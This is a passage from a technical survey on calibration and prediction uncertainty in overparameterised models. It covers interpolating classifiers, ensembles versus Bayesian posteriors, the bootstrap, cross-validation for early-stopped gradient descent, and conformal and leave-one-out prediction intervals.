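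With a vanishing ridge penalty, the classifier is overconfident at every model size. It is most overconfident at the interpolation threshold, which for a classifier is the size at which the training data become separable. There, when the classifier gives the label +1 a probability of 75%, the label is +1 only half of the time, which is no better than chance. Beyond the threshold, calibration improves as the model grows. Clarté and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation can improve calibration when the number of examples is fixed.

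This is double descent in calibration. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak in the error rate, but whether a ridge penalty removes the peak in calibration error depends on how the modeller chooses it.

| Method | Calibration at a stated 75% | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing penalty | Overconfident, with a peak at the threshold | Peak at the threshold |
| Penalty with the lowest error rate | Still overconfident, with a peak | Lowest of the practical methods |
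| Penalty with the lowest logistic risk | Better, moving from over- to underconfidence as the model grows | Slightly higher |
| Empirical Bayes | Very close to correct at every size | Slightly higher |
| Lowest-error penalty, then temperature scaling | Off by around 0.1 percentage points, with no peak | Same as without scaling |

Empirical Bayes averages the predictions of many weight vectors, favouring those that fit the data and have a plausible length. The range of plausible lengths is estimated from the training data. Sampling the vectors can take a great deal of computation in high dimensions. Temperature scaling takes much less, since it only divides all the scores by a single number fitted on held-out data.

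The table shows a trade-off between accuracy and calibration when a single penalty controls both. The error rate depends only on the direction of the weights, whereas calibration also depends on their length, so the best penalty for one need not be the best for the other. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) makes a related distinction by splitting the logistic risk into calibration error and refinement error, which is the part that remains after the best possible correction of the predicted probabilities. Temperature scaling removes most of the conflict, because the penalty can then be chosen for accuracy alone.

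Clarté and colleagues also examine the Laplace approximation, a Bayesian method that needs less computation and centres a normal distribution on the fitted weights. It always makes this classifier less confident. This helps when the original classifier is overconfident, but worsens calibration when it was already well calibrated. In one setting, it turned an overconfident classifier into an underconfident one.

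The results rest on normal inputs and fixed random features. A network that learns its features could behave differently, as Clarté and colleagues acknowledge.

### Deep networks

In 2017, Guo and colleagues brought the overconfidence of deep networks to wide attention. Bai and colleagues quote one result from that work, in which a wide residual network classifying photographs into 100 classes assigned its top class an average probability of 87%, but only 72% of its predictions were correct. Making the networks deeper or wider increased the overconfidence, even when it improved accuracy. This encouraged the view that overparameterisation was the cause.

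Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, found the same overconfidence in a small image classifier, the residual network ResNet-18, trained on 5,000 photographs from ten classes, with 20 repetitions. The average probability assigned to the top class was 92.0%, but accuracy was only 75.2%. The expected calibration error was 0.168, equal to the gap between confidence and accuracy, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence. Temperature scaling, dividing the scores by about 2.8, reduced the calibration error to 0.015.

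Hedges also tested whether growing weights were responsible, by removing the part of each layer's gradient that points along its current weights. A step can then no longer reduce the loss just by rescaling that layer. The calibration error fell only to 0.161, a difference that could be due to chance. In a wider network, it fell from 0.14 to 0.12 over five repetitions.

For ResNet-18, the final weights had the same norm with and without this change, but the scores were somewhat smaller with it. The norm of all the weights together is therefore a poor guide to a deep network's confidence. One likely reason is that the normalisation layers in residual networks cancel the scale of many weights.

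In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained the small residual network ResNet-20 on 45,000 photographs from ten classes, using cross-entropy, the version of logistic loss for several classes. They compared four optimisers: stochastic gradient descent (SGD), AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), Muon, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss changes little when they are perturbed. The last column shows the effect of adding two penalties that discourage predictions from changing abruptly near the training images.

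| Optimiser | Test accuracy | Calibration error, training data | Calibration error, test data | Test data, with the added penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 0.000 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 0.000 | 0.061 | 0.045 |
| Muon | 80.3% | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| SAM | 85.0% | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The training column shows the classification version of the zero-residual problem. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its calibration error on those examples is the average gap between its confidence and 100%. Raising its confidence to 100% on every example removes this error, even if the labels are noisy. Training data therefore can't reveal an interpolating classifier's overconfidence.

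Morosini and colleagues bound the calibration error on the training data using the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. When all the margins are positive, this error lies between 1/K times and K − 1 times the average of e^(−margin), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a margin of 10 on every example, it is at most about 0.0004. Models trained with the Muon optimiser had unusually large training margins, but their calibration error on test data was no lower than that of models trained with AdamW.

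All the networks in the table have the same number of parameters, but their calibration errors on test data differ fourfold. The number of parameters therefore does not determine a trained network's calibration. SAM also gave the highest accuracy, so part of its calibration advantage may come from fewer errors rather than lower confidence.

Remedies that work with one optimiser can fail with another. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well, lowered the test error from 0.081 to 0.029 with SGD but raised it from 0.020 to 0.089 with SAM. These experiments, like those of Hedges, cover only small image classifiers, so they provide little evidence about the calibration of large language models.

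### Classifiers trained with squared loss

With squared loss, the weights do not grow without bound. *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (2020) found that squared loss matched or beat the accuracy of cross-entropy on 22 of 28 tasks, but accuracy alone does not show that a classifier is well calibrated.

Let η(x) be the true probability of the label +1. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* that the output minimising the expected squared loss is 2η(x) − 1, so a user can read (1 + output)/2 as a probability. They prove that very wide networks trained with squared loss estimate η(x) consistently. For noisy labels, their analysis includes a ridge penalty, so it does not cover networks that interpolate.

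A minimum-norm interpolator outputs exactly +1 or −1 at the training inputs, so its predicted probabilities there are 100% or 0%, however noisy the labels. The gap between the predicted and true probabilities is half the gap between the output and 2η(x) − 1, so the calibration error in Wu and colleagues' sense is a quarter of the excess error. If 2η(x) − 1 is linear in the features and overfitting is benign, this error tends to zero, so the classifier's probabilities on new inputs approach the true ones even though it fits every noisy training label. A logistic classifier trained to convergence on noisy labels can't do this, because its probabilities end up at 0 or 1 almost everywhere.

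This advantage depends on the features. Suppose they all have equal variance, γ = 2, and 2η(x) − 1 has mean zero and variance 0.25. The label noise then has average variance 0.75, and the earlier formula gives an excess error of about 0.25 × ½ + 0.75 = 0.875. The calibration error is about 0.22 before clipping the stated probabilities to between 0 and 1. Predicting 50% for every input would give 0.06.

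*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) added the average squared output for the incorrect classes to the cross-entropy loss. In its experiments, this combined loss gave better calibration than either cross-entropy or a rescaled squared loss on 26 of 32 tasks.

How the user converts outputs into probabilities can matter more than the loss. Morosini and colleagues also trained networks with squared loss and found them severely underconfident. With ten classes, squared loss trains a network to output 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They converted these outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each output and divides each result by the sum of the results, so even a perfect fit gives the correct class a probability of only e/(e + 9), or about 23%.

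The 23% comes from applying softmax to outputs that were already on a probability scale. Morosini and colleagues attribute it to squared loss, which in their view does not favour accurate probabilities. But squared loss does favour them if the user reads the outputs directly as probabilities.

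## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods recover the missing uncertainty?

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data, and the spread of their predictions is used as a measure of uncertainty. If the models differ only in their random starting weights, the spread reflects the directions in weight space that the training data leave undetermined. Its size depends on the scale of the starting weights, which the modeller chooses before seeing any data. The spread leaves out uncertainty due to noise in the training labels, because all the models fit the same noise. Bayesian methods can account for both sources of uncertainty, but the user has to supply the noise variance, which can't be estimated from an interpolator's training residuals because they are all zero.

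### Variance from random starts

Let the entries of the starting vector w₀ be independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. Gradient descent preserves the null-space part of the start, so each member ends at ŵ + Πw₀, where Π projects onto the null space. At a test input x it predicts

ŵ·x + w₀·(Πx)

Only the second term differs between members, and its variance over random starts is

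s²‖Πx‖²

In the one-point example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, the variance is 0 at the training input, which has no null-space part. The input (1, 0) has a null-space part of squared length 2²/5, so the variance there is 0.8s². The input (2, −1) lies entirely in the null space and has squared length 5, so the variance there is 5s².

The formula for the ensemble's spread does not include the labels, so an ensemble trained on pure noise has the same spread as one trained on exact measurements. Averaging the members does not remove the label noise, because the average tends to ŵ·x, the prediction of a single model that starts at zero.

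### The match with a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior distribution for the true weights and conditions it on the data, which gives the posterior distribution. Suppose the prior makes the entries of w\* independent normal numbers with mean zero and standard deviation κ, and the labels contain no noise. The labels then determine the row-space part of w\* exactly, and that part is ŵ. They contain no information about the null-space part, which keeps its prior distribution. The posterior variance of w\*·x is therefore

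κ²‖Πx‖²

If s = κ, the ensemble members are exact samples from the posterior. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that for any other s, the ensemble variance is wrong by a factor of (s/κ)². Doubling the starting weights quadruples the reported uncertainty even though the data are unchanged. Modellers usually choose s to make training work well, so it need not reflect anyone's beliefs about the true weights.

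Young checked the variance formula with 20 examples, 60 parameters and ensembles of 256 members, varying s by a factor of about 300. The median relative error was 1.9%, which is about the sampling error expected from averaging the experiment's ten repeat ensembles. The ensemble variance equalled the Bayesian variance only where s equalled κ.

With noisy labels, the two differ even if s = κ. Bibas (2024), in *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data*, gives the Bayesian predictive variance for this model. Without the noise in the new label, it is

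σ² xᵀ(XᵀX + (σ²/κ²)I)⁻¹x

The corresponding posterior mean is the prediction of ridge regression, not of ŵ. For the minimum-norm fit, the training noise instead adds Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε to the weights of every member. Over repeated draws of the training labels, this changes the prediction at x with variance

σ² xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²Xx

The table gives all three variances for the one-point example, with s = κ = 1 and σ = 2.

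| Test input | Ensemble variance | Variance from absorbed noise | Bayesian posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2.22 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At the training input, every ensemble member reproduces the label exactly, so the ensemble shows no spread, even though the label noise they fit gives each prediction a variance of σ². The Bayesian analysis treats part of the label as noise. Its mean prediction there is 2.78, with a posterior standard deviation of about 1.5. If the true weights are (1, 1), the true mean is 3, which is close to that prediction.

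### How much of the error the spread covers

For standardised features, the ensemble variance averages s²(d − n) over test inputs. If s² = r²/d, the starting vectors are about as long as the true weight vector, and the average becomes r²(1 − 1/γ). This equals the lost-signal term in the excess error of ŵ, but the ensemble variance omits the absorbed-noise term, σ²/(γ − 1).

The next table gives the results for r² = σ² = 1 in the proportional regime. The intervals extend 1.645√(σ² + ensemble variance) on either side of ŵ·x, so they rely on the user knowing σ and choosing s well.

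| γ | Excess error of ŵ | Ensemble variance | Coverage of nominal 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.09 | 0.09 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 89% |

At γ = 10, most of the error comes from signal that the fit fails to recover, and the ensemble does well. Near the interpolation threshold, the ensemble's coverage is barely higher than the 38% of an interval that ignores fitting error.

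A larger s would widen the intervals, but at γ = 1.1, s² would have to be 111 times as large to give the right average width, and the user could not calculate that factor without knowing the excess error. The extra width could also go to the wrong inputs. In the one-point example, no value of s widens the interval at (1, 2), where the error from absorbed noise is largest.

### More data from the same place

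Young objects to the way textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data would remove, because whether data remove it depends on where they come from. In the one-point example, further measurements at (1, 2) would never change the uncertainty at (2, −1), but a single measurement at (2, −1) would remove most of it if the noise is small.

Young's example has two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit. Labels at input 0 are coin flips unrelated to the bit, and labels at input 1 equal the bit with 90% probability. All the training data come from input 0, so they contain no information about the bit. However large the data set, learning the bit would reduce uncertainty about the label at input 1 by 0.368 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits).

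An ensemble can miss this uncertainty completely. Young considers models trained on a population of such problems, for which the best prediction at input 1 is 50%. As training improves, every member approaches that prediction, so their disagreement vanishes. In ten repeats with ensembles of eight small networks, the average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

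Here a single prediction is optimal, unlike in interpolation of one fixed data set. In both settings, the disagreement does not depend on how much information the data contain about the label in question.

### Ensembles with different random features

Members can also differ in their features. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study ensembles in which each member draws its own d random features and then fits the same n examples by the minimum-norm rule. They prove that when d exceeds n, the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction of one model with infinitely many features. This holds at every input, under mild conditions on the features. (Standard ReLU features don't strictly meet the conditions, but arbitrarily close smooth approximations do.)

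The ensemble variance is by definition the expected squared distance between one member's prediction and the ensemble average. By the theorem, it is also the expected squared change in prediction from replacing a member with an infinitely large model. Dern and colleagues conclude that the variance measures the effect of more capacity and is not in general a standard measure of uncertainty.

The exception is Gaussian features. Let k(x, x′) be the expected product of a random feature's values at x and x′, let K be the matrix of these values for the training inputs, and let k(x, X) be the row of values between x and the training inputs. A Gaussian process, which places a normal prior with covariance k directly on functions, has the noiseless posterior variance

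G(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, this is ‖Πx‖². With Gaussian features, the ensemble variance is

G(x) · yᵀK⁻¹y/(d − n − 1)

so it is proportional to the Gaussian-process variance. The multiplier, however, depends on d. In the one-point example with the linear kernel, G(x) is 0.8 at (1, 0) and yᵀK⁻¹y is 5, which gives a variance of 4/(d − 2). That is 0.4 with 12 random features and 0.04 with 102, although the training data say no more about (1, 0) in one case than in the other.

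If the labels are a noiseless draw from this Gaussian process, yᵀK⁻¹y equals n on average, and the multiplier is close to 1/(γ − 1). The ensemble variance then matches the posterior variance on average only near γ = 2. With 6 examples and 200 features, as in several of the paper's simulations, it would be about 3% of the posterior variance. A user could still rank inputs by uncertainty, but would need to rescale the variance to set interval widths.

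For other features, the ensemble variance and the Gaussian-process variance can even rank inputs differently. Dern and colleagues construct two test inputs with the same Gaussian-process variance but ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 16/9. Their example has one feature and one training point, so it is at the interpolation threshold, not above it. In an overparameterised simulation with 6 noisy observations of a sine wave, 200 ReLU features and 20,000 models, the two variances had clearly different shapes across the input range. Other random seeds, a different activation function and two-dimensional inputs gave the same result.

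The paper also compares ensembles with single models that have the same total number of parameters. Their test errors were nearly the same for three-layer networks trained on 12,000 California house prices. The theoretical bound for finite ensembles is weaker than the discussion of it suggests, since one of its terms does not shrink as the number of features grows. The evidence for near-equality at finite size is therefore mainly experimental. Contrary to the theory, two large ensembles agreed with each other more closely than two large single networks did in one experiment. Dern and colleagues suspect that the large single networks trained less stably, but did not test this.

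### Turning members into posterior samples

Researchers can also use the match between ensembles and posteriors to draw posterior samples. Young traces the idea to 2018 work by Osband and colleagues, which showed that ensemble members become posterior samples if each starts at a draw from the prior and training keeps it anchored to that draw. This approach is called sample-then-optimise.

For linear regression with normal noise, the recipe has a short form. For each member, draw w₀ from the prior, add fresh noise ε̃ with variance σ² to the labels, and minimise

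‖y + ε̃ − Xw‖² + (σ²/κ²)‖w − w₀‖²

Each minimiser is an exact sample from the posterior. In the one-point example with κ = 1 and σ = 2, a member predicts

(4/9)(w₀·x) + (5/9)(5 + ε̃)

at x = (1, 2). The start contributes a variance of 80/81 and the added noise 100/81, which together make the 2.22 in the table above. Without noise, the penalty disappears and the recipe reduces to ordinary gradient descent from a prior draw.

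Wide neural networks need a further change. In the linearised model, the ensemble members are posterior samples for the neural tangent kernel only if the covariance of the initial functions equals that kernel. Standard initialisation generally does not satisfy this condition, because the tangent kernel includes the effect of changing the weights in every layer. In 2020, He and colleagues proposed kernel-based ensembles that satisfy it by changing either the initial functions or the training targets. These changes are closely related, because adding a fixed random function to a network's output has the same effect on training as subtracting that function from the targets.

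An ensemble can also account for absorbed noise while still interpolating. If each member fits its own noisy copy of the labels exactly, the variance at x becomes

s²‖Πx‖² + σ² xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²Xx

With s² = r²/d, its average equals the full excess error of ŵ, and nominal 90% intervals contain 90% of new labels in the proportional regime. At γ = 2 and r² = σ² = 1, these intervals extend 2.60 on either side of the prediction. Bayesian posterior intervals achieve the same coverage with only 2.19 on either side, because the posterior mean is more accurate than ŵ.

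Both methods depend on values of r² and σ² that the user must supply. If the assumed σ² is too small, the posterior intervals are too narrow. Empirical Bayes, which worked well for classification, estimates such values from the training data. It uses the probability of the labels under the prior rather than the residuals of an interpolator.

### Resampling the data

The bootstrap is meant to avoid these assumptions. It refits the model to many resamples, each made by drawing n examples from the training set with replacement, and uses the variation between fits to estimate the uncertainty due to the data. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct examples. Repeated examples don't change an interpolating fit, so each refit is a minimum-norm fit to a smaller data set.

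Since ŵ fits every label, each refit is the projection of ŵ onto the span of the resampled inputs. All the refits therefore lie in the row space and predict zero at any input in the null space. The bootstrap gives no uncertainty at these inputs, although random starts give the most there.

For standardised features with r² = σ² = 1, the limiting formulas for the length of ŵ give the average squared distance between ŵ and its bootstrap refits. At γ = 1.1 this distance is 8.98, not far below the true excess error of 10.09. At γ = 2 it is 0.72, compared with a true excess error of 1.50, and at γ = 10 it is 0.08, compared with 1.01. The bootstrap does best near the threshold, where noise causes most of the error, and fails when most of the error comes from lost signal.

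Problems begin below the threshold. When d/n is close to 0.63, a resample has about as many distinct examples as the model has parameters, so the refits vary enormously even though the excess error of the original least-squares fit is only about 1.7σ². Another version of the bootstrap keeps the inputs and makes new labels by adding resampled residuals to the fitted values. An interpolator's residuals are all zero, so every new data set is a copy of the original and the estimated uncertainty is zero.

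Wu and Sun (2023), in *Ensemble linear interpolators*, cite a 2018 study by El Karoui and Purdom, which concluded that a universal and robust bootstrap for regression weights may not be possible in high dimensions. Wu and Sun find this unsurprising, because the data stop identifying the weights as d approaches n. They add that prediction does not have this difficulty. The distances above show that resampling can still misjudge the error of a model's predictions, even though a model can predict well without identifying its weights.

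Averaging the refits, called bagging, works better for improving the prediction. Wu and Sun prove that the bagged fit's error stays bounded at every γ, while the error of ŵ diverges at the threshold. For features of equal variance, bagging is equivalent to ridge regression. The bagged fit no longer reproduces the labels, and in the limit its training error is a linear function of its prediction error. The average of an ensemble of random starts still interpolates, so its training error is zero whatever its prediction error.

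### Separating training randomness from data randomness

The variance of a trained network over both sources of randomness splits into two parts. Let h\* be the average prediction over all random starts for a given training set. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, write the variance for an ensemble of m networks as

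variance of h\* over training sets + (1/m) × average variance over starts

A larger ensemble reduces only the second part. Estimating the first part by brute force would require training an ensemble on each of many resampled data sets.

Huang and colleagues remove the effect of the starting weights by training one extra network. It starts from the same weights as the original and trains on the same inputs, but the label for each input is the average output of an untrained network, which is usually zero. They then subtract the extra network's prediction from the original's and add back that average output.

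In the linear model, this works because gradient descent from w₀ ends at ŵ + Πw₀ with the real labels and at Πw₀ with zero labels, so subtracting the second from the first leaves ŵ. In the one-point example, a run from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1) with the real label and stays at (2, −1) with the label 0. The difference is (1, 2), the minimum-norm fit.

To measure the remaining data variability, Huang and colleagues either split the data into batches or use a "cheap bootstrap", which needs very few resamples. One resample is enough in principle, bringing the total to four networks. Because the resulting variance estimate is rough, the interval uses a large multiplier. At a nominal level of 90%, it extends 6.3 times the difference between the original and resampled predictions.

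The tests of the method used very wide networks and sums of sine functions, with 2 to 16 inputs and 128 to 1,024 training examples. The target was the true mean at one fixed input, and each setting used 100 simulated training sets. The table shows the range of coverage across the 16 settings. The last row gives results for a common approximate Bayesian method that randomly switches off network units.

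| Method | Nominal 90% | Nominal 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | 92–96% | 95–99% |
| Cheap bootstrap | 94–99% | 97–100% |
| Dropout | 80–97% | 86–99% |

Removing the effect of the random start also made predictions more accurate. With 8 inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 0.00085 for one network, 0.00038 for an ensemble of five and 0.00020 for the corrected network. If the corrected network's error contains no variance from the random start, that variance accounts for about three quarters of the single network's error. The 1/m rule then gives an error of 0.00033 for the ensemble, reasonably close to the measured 0.00038.

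These results do not establish coverage for interpolators of noisy data. The intervals are for the mean, not for new labels, and the noise in the simulations had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The theory also adds a ridge penalty towards the starting weights and lets the number of examples grow while the kernel stays fixed, so it does not cover the proportional regime, where the bootstrap has the problems described above.

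### A worst-case measure of uncertainty

In *Distribution Free Uncertainty for the Minimum Norm Solution of Over-parameterized Linear Regression*, Bibas and Feder (2021) measure uncertainty without assuming a prior or random data. They compare a forecaster with a reference learner that is given the new label in advance but has to choose one weight vector that fits both the training data and that label. The forecaster's regret is its log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability density it gives to the label) minus the reference learner's. Their measure of uncertainty is the smallest regret that a forecaster can guarantee whatever the label is.

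With more parameters than examples, the reference learner could fit any new label exactly and the regret would be infinite. Bibas and Feder therefore allow only weight vectors no longer than ŵ. This makes the regret informative because of how the minimum norm changes when one more example (x, y) joins the training set:

new squared norm = ‖ŵ‖² + (y − ŵ·x)²/‖Πx‖²

In the one-point example, the model predicts 1 at (1, 0). Fitting a label of 3 there instead would give the weights (3, 1) and add 4/0.8 = 5 to the squared norm, bringing it to 10. If x is almost in the row space, ‖Πx‖² is small, and fitting any label far from the prediction requires weights with a much larger norm. The limit on the norm excludes these weights, so the reference learner has little advantage over the forecaster.

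Their upper bound on the regret increases with ‖Πx‖² and with xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²Xx. These are the same two quantities that determine the ensemble variance and the variance from absorbed noise. When Πx is zero, the bound becomes

ln(1 + xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²Xx)

At (1, 2) this is ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the variance from random starts is zero.

In a simulation with 8 training points and cosine features, the regret was low near the training points and higher between them. It was larger with 10 features than with 20 or 50, which fits the usual instability near the interpolation threshold. Bibas and Feder also varied the number of training examples on nine UCI regression data sets. Both the test log-loss and the regret peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of features, and fell as the number of examples dropped below that. These data sets have only 4 to 16 features, so the overparameterised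 fits used at most about 15 examples.

Bibas later tested whether the regret identifies unreliable predictions. The clearest result came from data on naval propulsion, where the average log-loss was 1.12 for the 80% of test cases with the lowest regret and 1.8 for all of them, which implies about 4.5 for the remaining 20%. In the thesis, Bibas also reports that the minimax forecaster had a lower log-loss than the minimum-norm fit on six data sets and about the same on the others.

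The regret can thus rank predictions by reliability, but it does not give an interval with known coverage. A low value means the forecaster does nearly as well as the reference learner, but both may still be far from the truth. The calculation also requires a noise variance, which Bibas and Feder chose with validation data.

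## Which corrections restore valid coverage?

Methods that measure errors on examples the model did not train on can restore coverage, even for an interpolator. Early stopping and ridge penalties can't do this on their own, because they still leave training residuals that are too small. But they make the fit more accurate, which narrows the intervals that other methods build around it.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

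Ridge regression minimises

(1/2n)‖y − Xw‖² + (a/2)‖w‖²

where a is the penalty. It fits a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + a) of the i-th component of the labels, while k steps of gradient descent from zero fit 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)ᵏ. In weak directions, the two fractions nearly agree if a = 1/(ηk). The table compares 20 steps of size 0.5 with the matching penalty of 0.1.

| λ_i | Gradient descent | Ridge, a = 0.1 | Penalty that would match gradient descent exactly |
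|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999% | 91% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 50% | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |

Both methods leave the weak directions mostly unfitted, and these amplify noise most. Gradient descent fits the strong directions more fully. It acts like ridge regression with a penalty that differs by direction and depends on the training inputs.

Early-stopped gradient descent and ridge regression can be almost equally accurate. In the earlier example with standardised features, γ = 2 and r² = σ² = 1, the best ridge penalty gave an excess error of about 0.78. Gradient descent with small steps also reaches about 0.78 when ηk is near 0.35.

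Gradient descent's training residuals are then too small by about the same factor as the ridge fit's, so intervals built from them under-cover just as badly.

### Estimating the error at each step

Generalised cross-validation tries to correct the training error with a single factor. Let H be the matrix that turns the training labels into fitted values, and tr(H) the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of the fitted fractions above. The estimate of the squared prediction error is

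(‖y − Hy‖²/n) / (1 − tr(H)/n)²

Generalised cross-validation works well for ridge regression, even in high dimensions. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* that it fails for gradient descent at almost every stopping time. They assume standardised normal features and a correct linear model, so the method fails even on simple data.

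The failure is easiest to see late in training. The residual decays slowest along u_n, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so both the numerator and the denominator eventually depend on that direction alone. Its shrinkage factor cancels, and the estimate approaches n(u_n·y)², which grows with the number of examples, while the true error does not. With a vanishing ridge penalty, the residuals in all directions shrink in proportion to the penalty, so no single direction dominates.

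In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 6,000 features, r = 5 and σ = 1, the estimate moved far from the true error as training went on. The paper gives r² + σ², or 26, as the limit of the true error, but that is the error of a model with all weights set to zero. Hastie and colleagues' formula gives 14.5. This apparent mistake does not affect the conclusion, since the estimate diverges either way.

Leave-one-out cross-validation does work. It trains on all examples but one, records the error on the one left out, and repeats this for every example. Patil and colleagues prove that the average of these squared errors converges to the true prediction error at all steps of gradient descent simultaneously. Choosing the step with the lowest estimate is therefore asymptotically as good as stopping at the best step. The true regression function need not be linear, but it must not change too abruptly.

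The individual signed leave-one-out errors also give prediction intervals. Adding their 5% and 95% quantiles to a prediction gives an interval whose coverage tends to 90% for the actual training set, not just on average over training sets. Patil and colleagues tested this with 2,500 examples, 5,000 correlated features, a nonlinear true function and heavy-tailed noise, and coverage stayed close to the nominal level throughout training.

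The theorem requires the total of all step sizes to stay bounded as n grows, so it does not cover the fully converged interpolator.

Leave-one-out errors are expensive to compute directly, because they take n training runs. Ridge regression has a shortcut that needs only the full fit:

leave-one-out error = training residual / (1 − H_ii)

The shortcut requires the penalty to stay the same when an example is left out. Gradient descent's implied penalties change with the training inputs, so the shortcut does not apply. Patil and colleagues derive another exact shortcut, which takes on the order of n³ + n²k + nk² operations when d is comparable to n, compared with n³k for the direct method. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, that is roughly 300 times fewer operations. They acknowledge that it still takes too much computation for large problems.

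Cross-validation with a few large folds takes less computation but can be badly biased in the proportional regime. For example, five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the examples, which raises γ from 1.1 to 1.375. With r² = σ² = 1, this lowers the excess error of the minimum-norm fit from 10.1 to 2.9, so the estimate is far too optimistic.

Bellec and Tan (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*, estimate the error at each step without retraining, using a weighted sum of the current and all earlier residual vectors. The first step from zero shows why earlier residuals help. In that step, training on example i moves its prediction towards its own label by (η/n)‖x_i‖²y_i. Adding this amount back to the residual gives the leave-one-out error. The residuals at the start are the labels, so this correction is a multiple of an earlier residual. Bellec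 and Tan's weight uses the average of ‖x_i‖² over the examples, and later steps need more terms of the same kind.

For normal inputs and noise and a fixed number of steps, the estimate is accurate to order 1/√n. The method also covers momentum and several algorithms for sparse regression. In simulations with 1,200 examples and 1,500 features, the estimate closely followed the true error, and both were lowest at iteration 8 and rose quickly afterwards. Gradient descent took about 3,000 iterations to converge.

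Bellec and Tan use their estimates to build confidence intervals for individual weights, not for new labels. But under their assumptions, the error on a new label is normally distributed given the training data. If V̂ is the estimated squared prediction error, the interval given by the prediction ± 1.645√V̂ should then cover about 90% of new labels.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction works with any finished model and does not require a normal distribution or a linear model. For a 90% interval with 99 held-out examples, the steps are:

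1. Set aside 99 examples at random and train the model on the rest.
2. Compute the absolute prediction error on each of the 99 examples.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, q.
4. For a new input, report the prediction ± q.

The interval contains the new label with probability at least 90% if the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable.

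The proof uses the rank of the new example's error among all 100 errors. If there are no ties, each rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. The new error is at most q exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only increase the coverage. For m held-out examples and nominal level τ, the same argument uses the error at position (m + 1)τ, rounded up.

The proof doesn't depend on how well the model fits its training data, so it still holds when the training residuals are zero. A poor model has large held-out errors, which make its intervals wide.

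The 90% coverage is an average over training sets and held-out sets. For independent draws with continuous errors, the coverage for one split follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, whose standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. With 999 held-out examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

Holding out data can make a minimum-norm fit more accurate, although it usually makes a model less accurate. Suppose there are 400 examples and 800 standardised features, with r² = σ² = 1. Holding out 99 examples raises γ from 2 to about 2.66 and lowers the excess error from 1.50 to 1.23, because the model has fewer noisy labels to fit. With the best ridge penalty, holding out the same examples raises the excess error from 0.78 to 0.83.

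### Leave-one-out intervals

The ridge shortcut breaks down for an interpolator, because the training residual and 1 − H_ii are both zero. Their ratio still has a limit as the penalty vanishes. With G = XXᵀ, the leave-one-out error of the minimum-norm fit is

R_i = [G⁻¹y]_i / [G⁻¹]_ii

One n × n matrix inverse therefore gives all n errors. Shen and colleagues prove the formula geometrically. They show that dropping an example projects ŵ onto the span of the remaining inputs, which removes only the part of ŵ along

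q_i = XᵀG⁻¹e_i

where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The vector q_i is perpendicular to every other input, its product with x_i is 1, and its squared length is [G⁻¹]_ii. Since q_i·ŵ is [G⁻¹y]_i, removing this part lowers the prediction at x_i by exactly R_i.

For the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 2), both with label 1, the entries of G⁻¹y are 2.5 and −1, and the diagonal entries of G⁻¹ are 4.5 and 1. Dividing the former by the latter gives leave-one-out errors of 0.56 and −1. We can check the second error directly. The minimum-norm fit to the first example alone is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 2 for the second input, so the error is 1 − 2 = −1. The training residuals of the full fit are both zero.

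Shen and colleagues also use leave-one-out errors to estimate the noise variance. Their estimate is unbiased when there are fewer parameters than examples, but too large on average when the model is overparameterised. Some overestimation is expected in that case, because the leave-one-out errors include signal the model fails to capture as well as noise.

The jackknife interval is ŵ·x plus or minus the 90% quantile of the |R_i|. Steinberger and Leeb (2016), in *Leave-one-out prediction intervals in linear regression models with many variables*, study a version that uses signed errors. They prove that its coverage, conditional on the training data, converges to the nominal level. The two main conditions are that the estimation error settles at a fixed value and that removing one example has a negligible effect on the fit.

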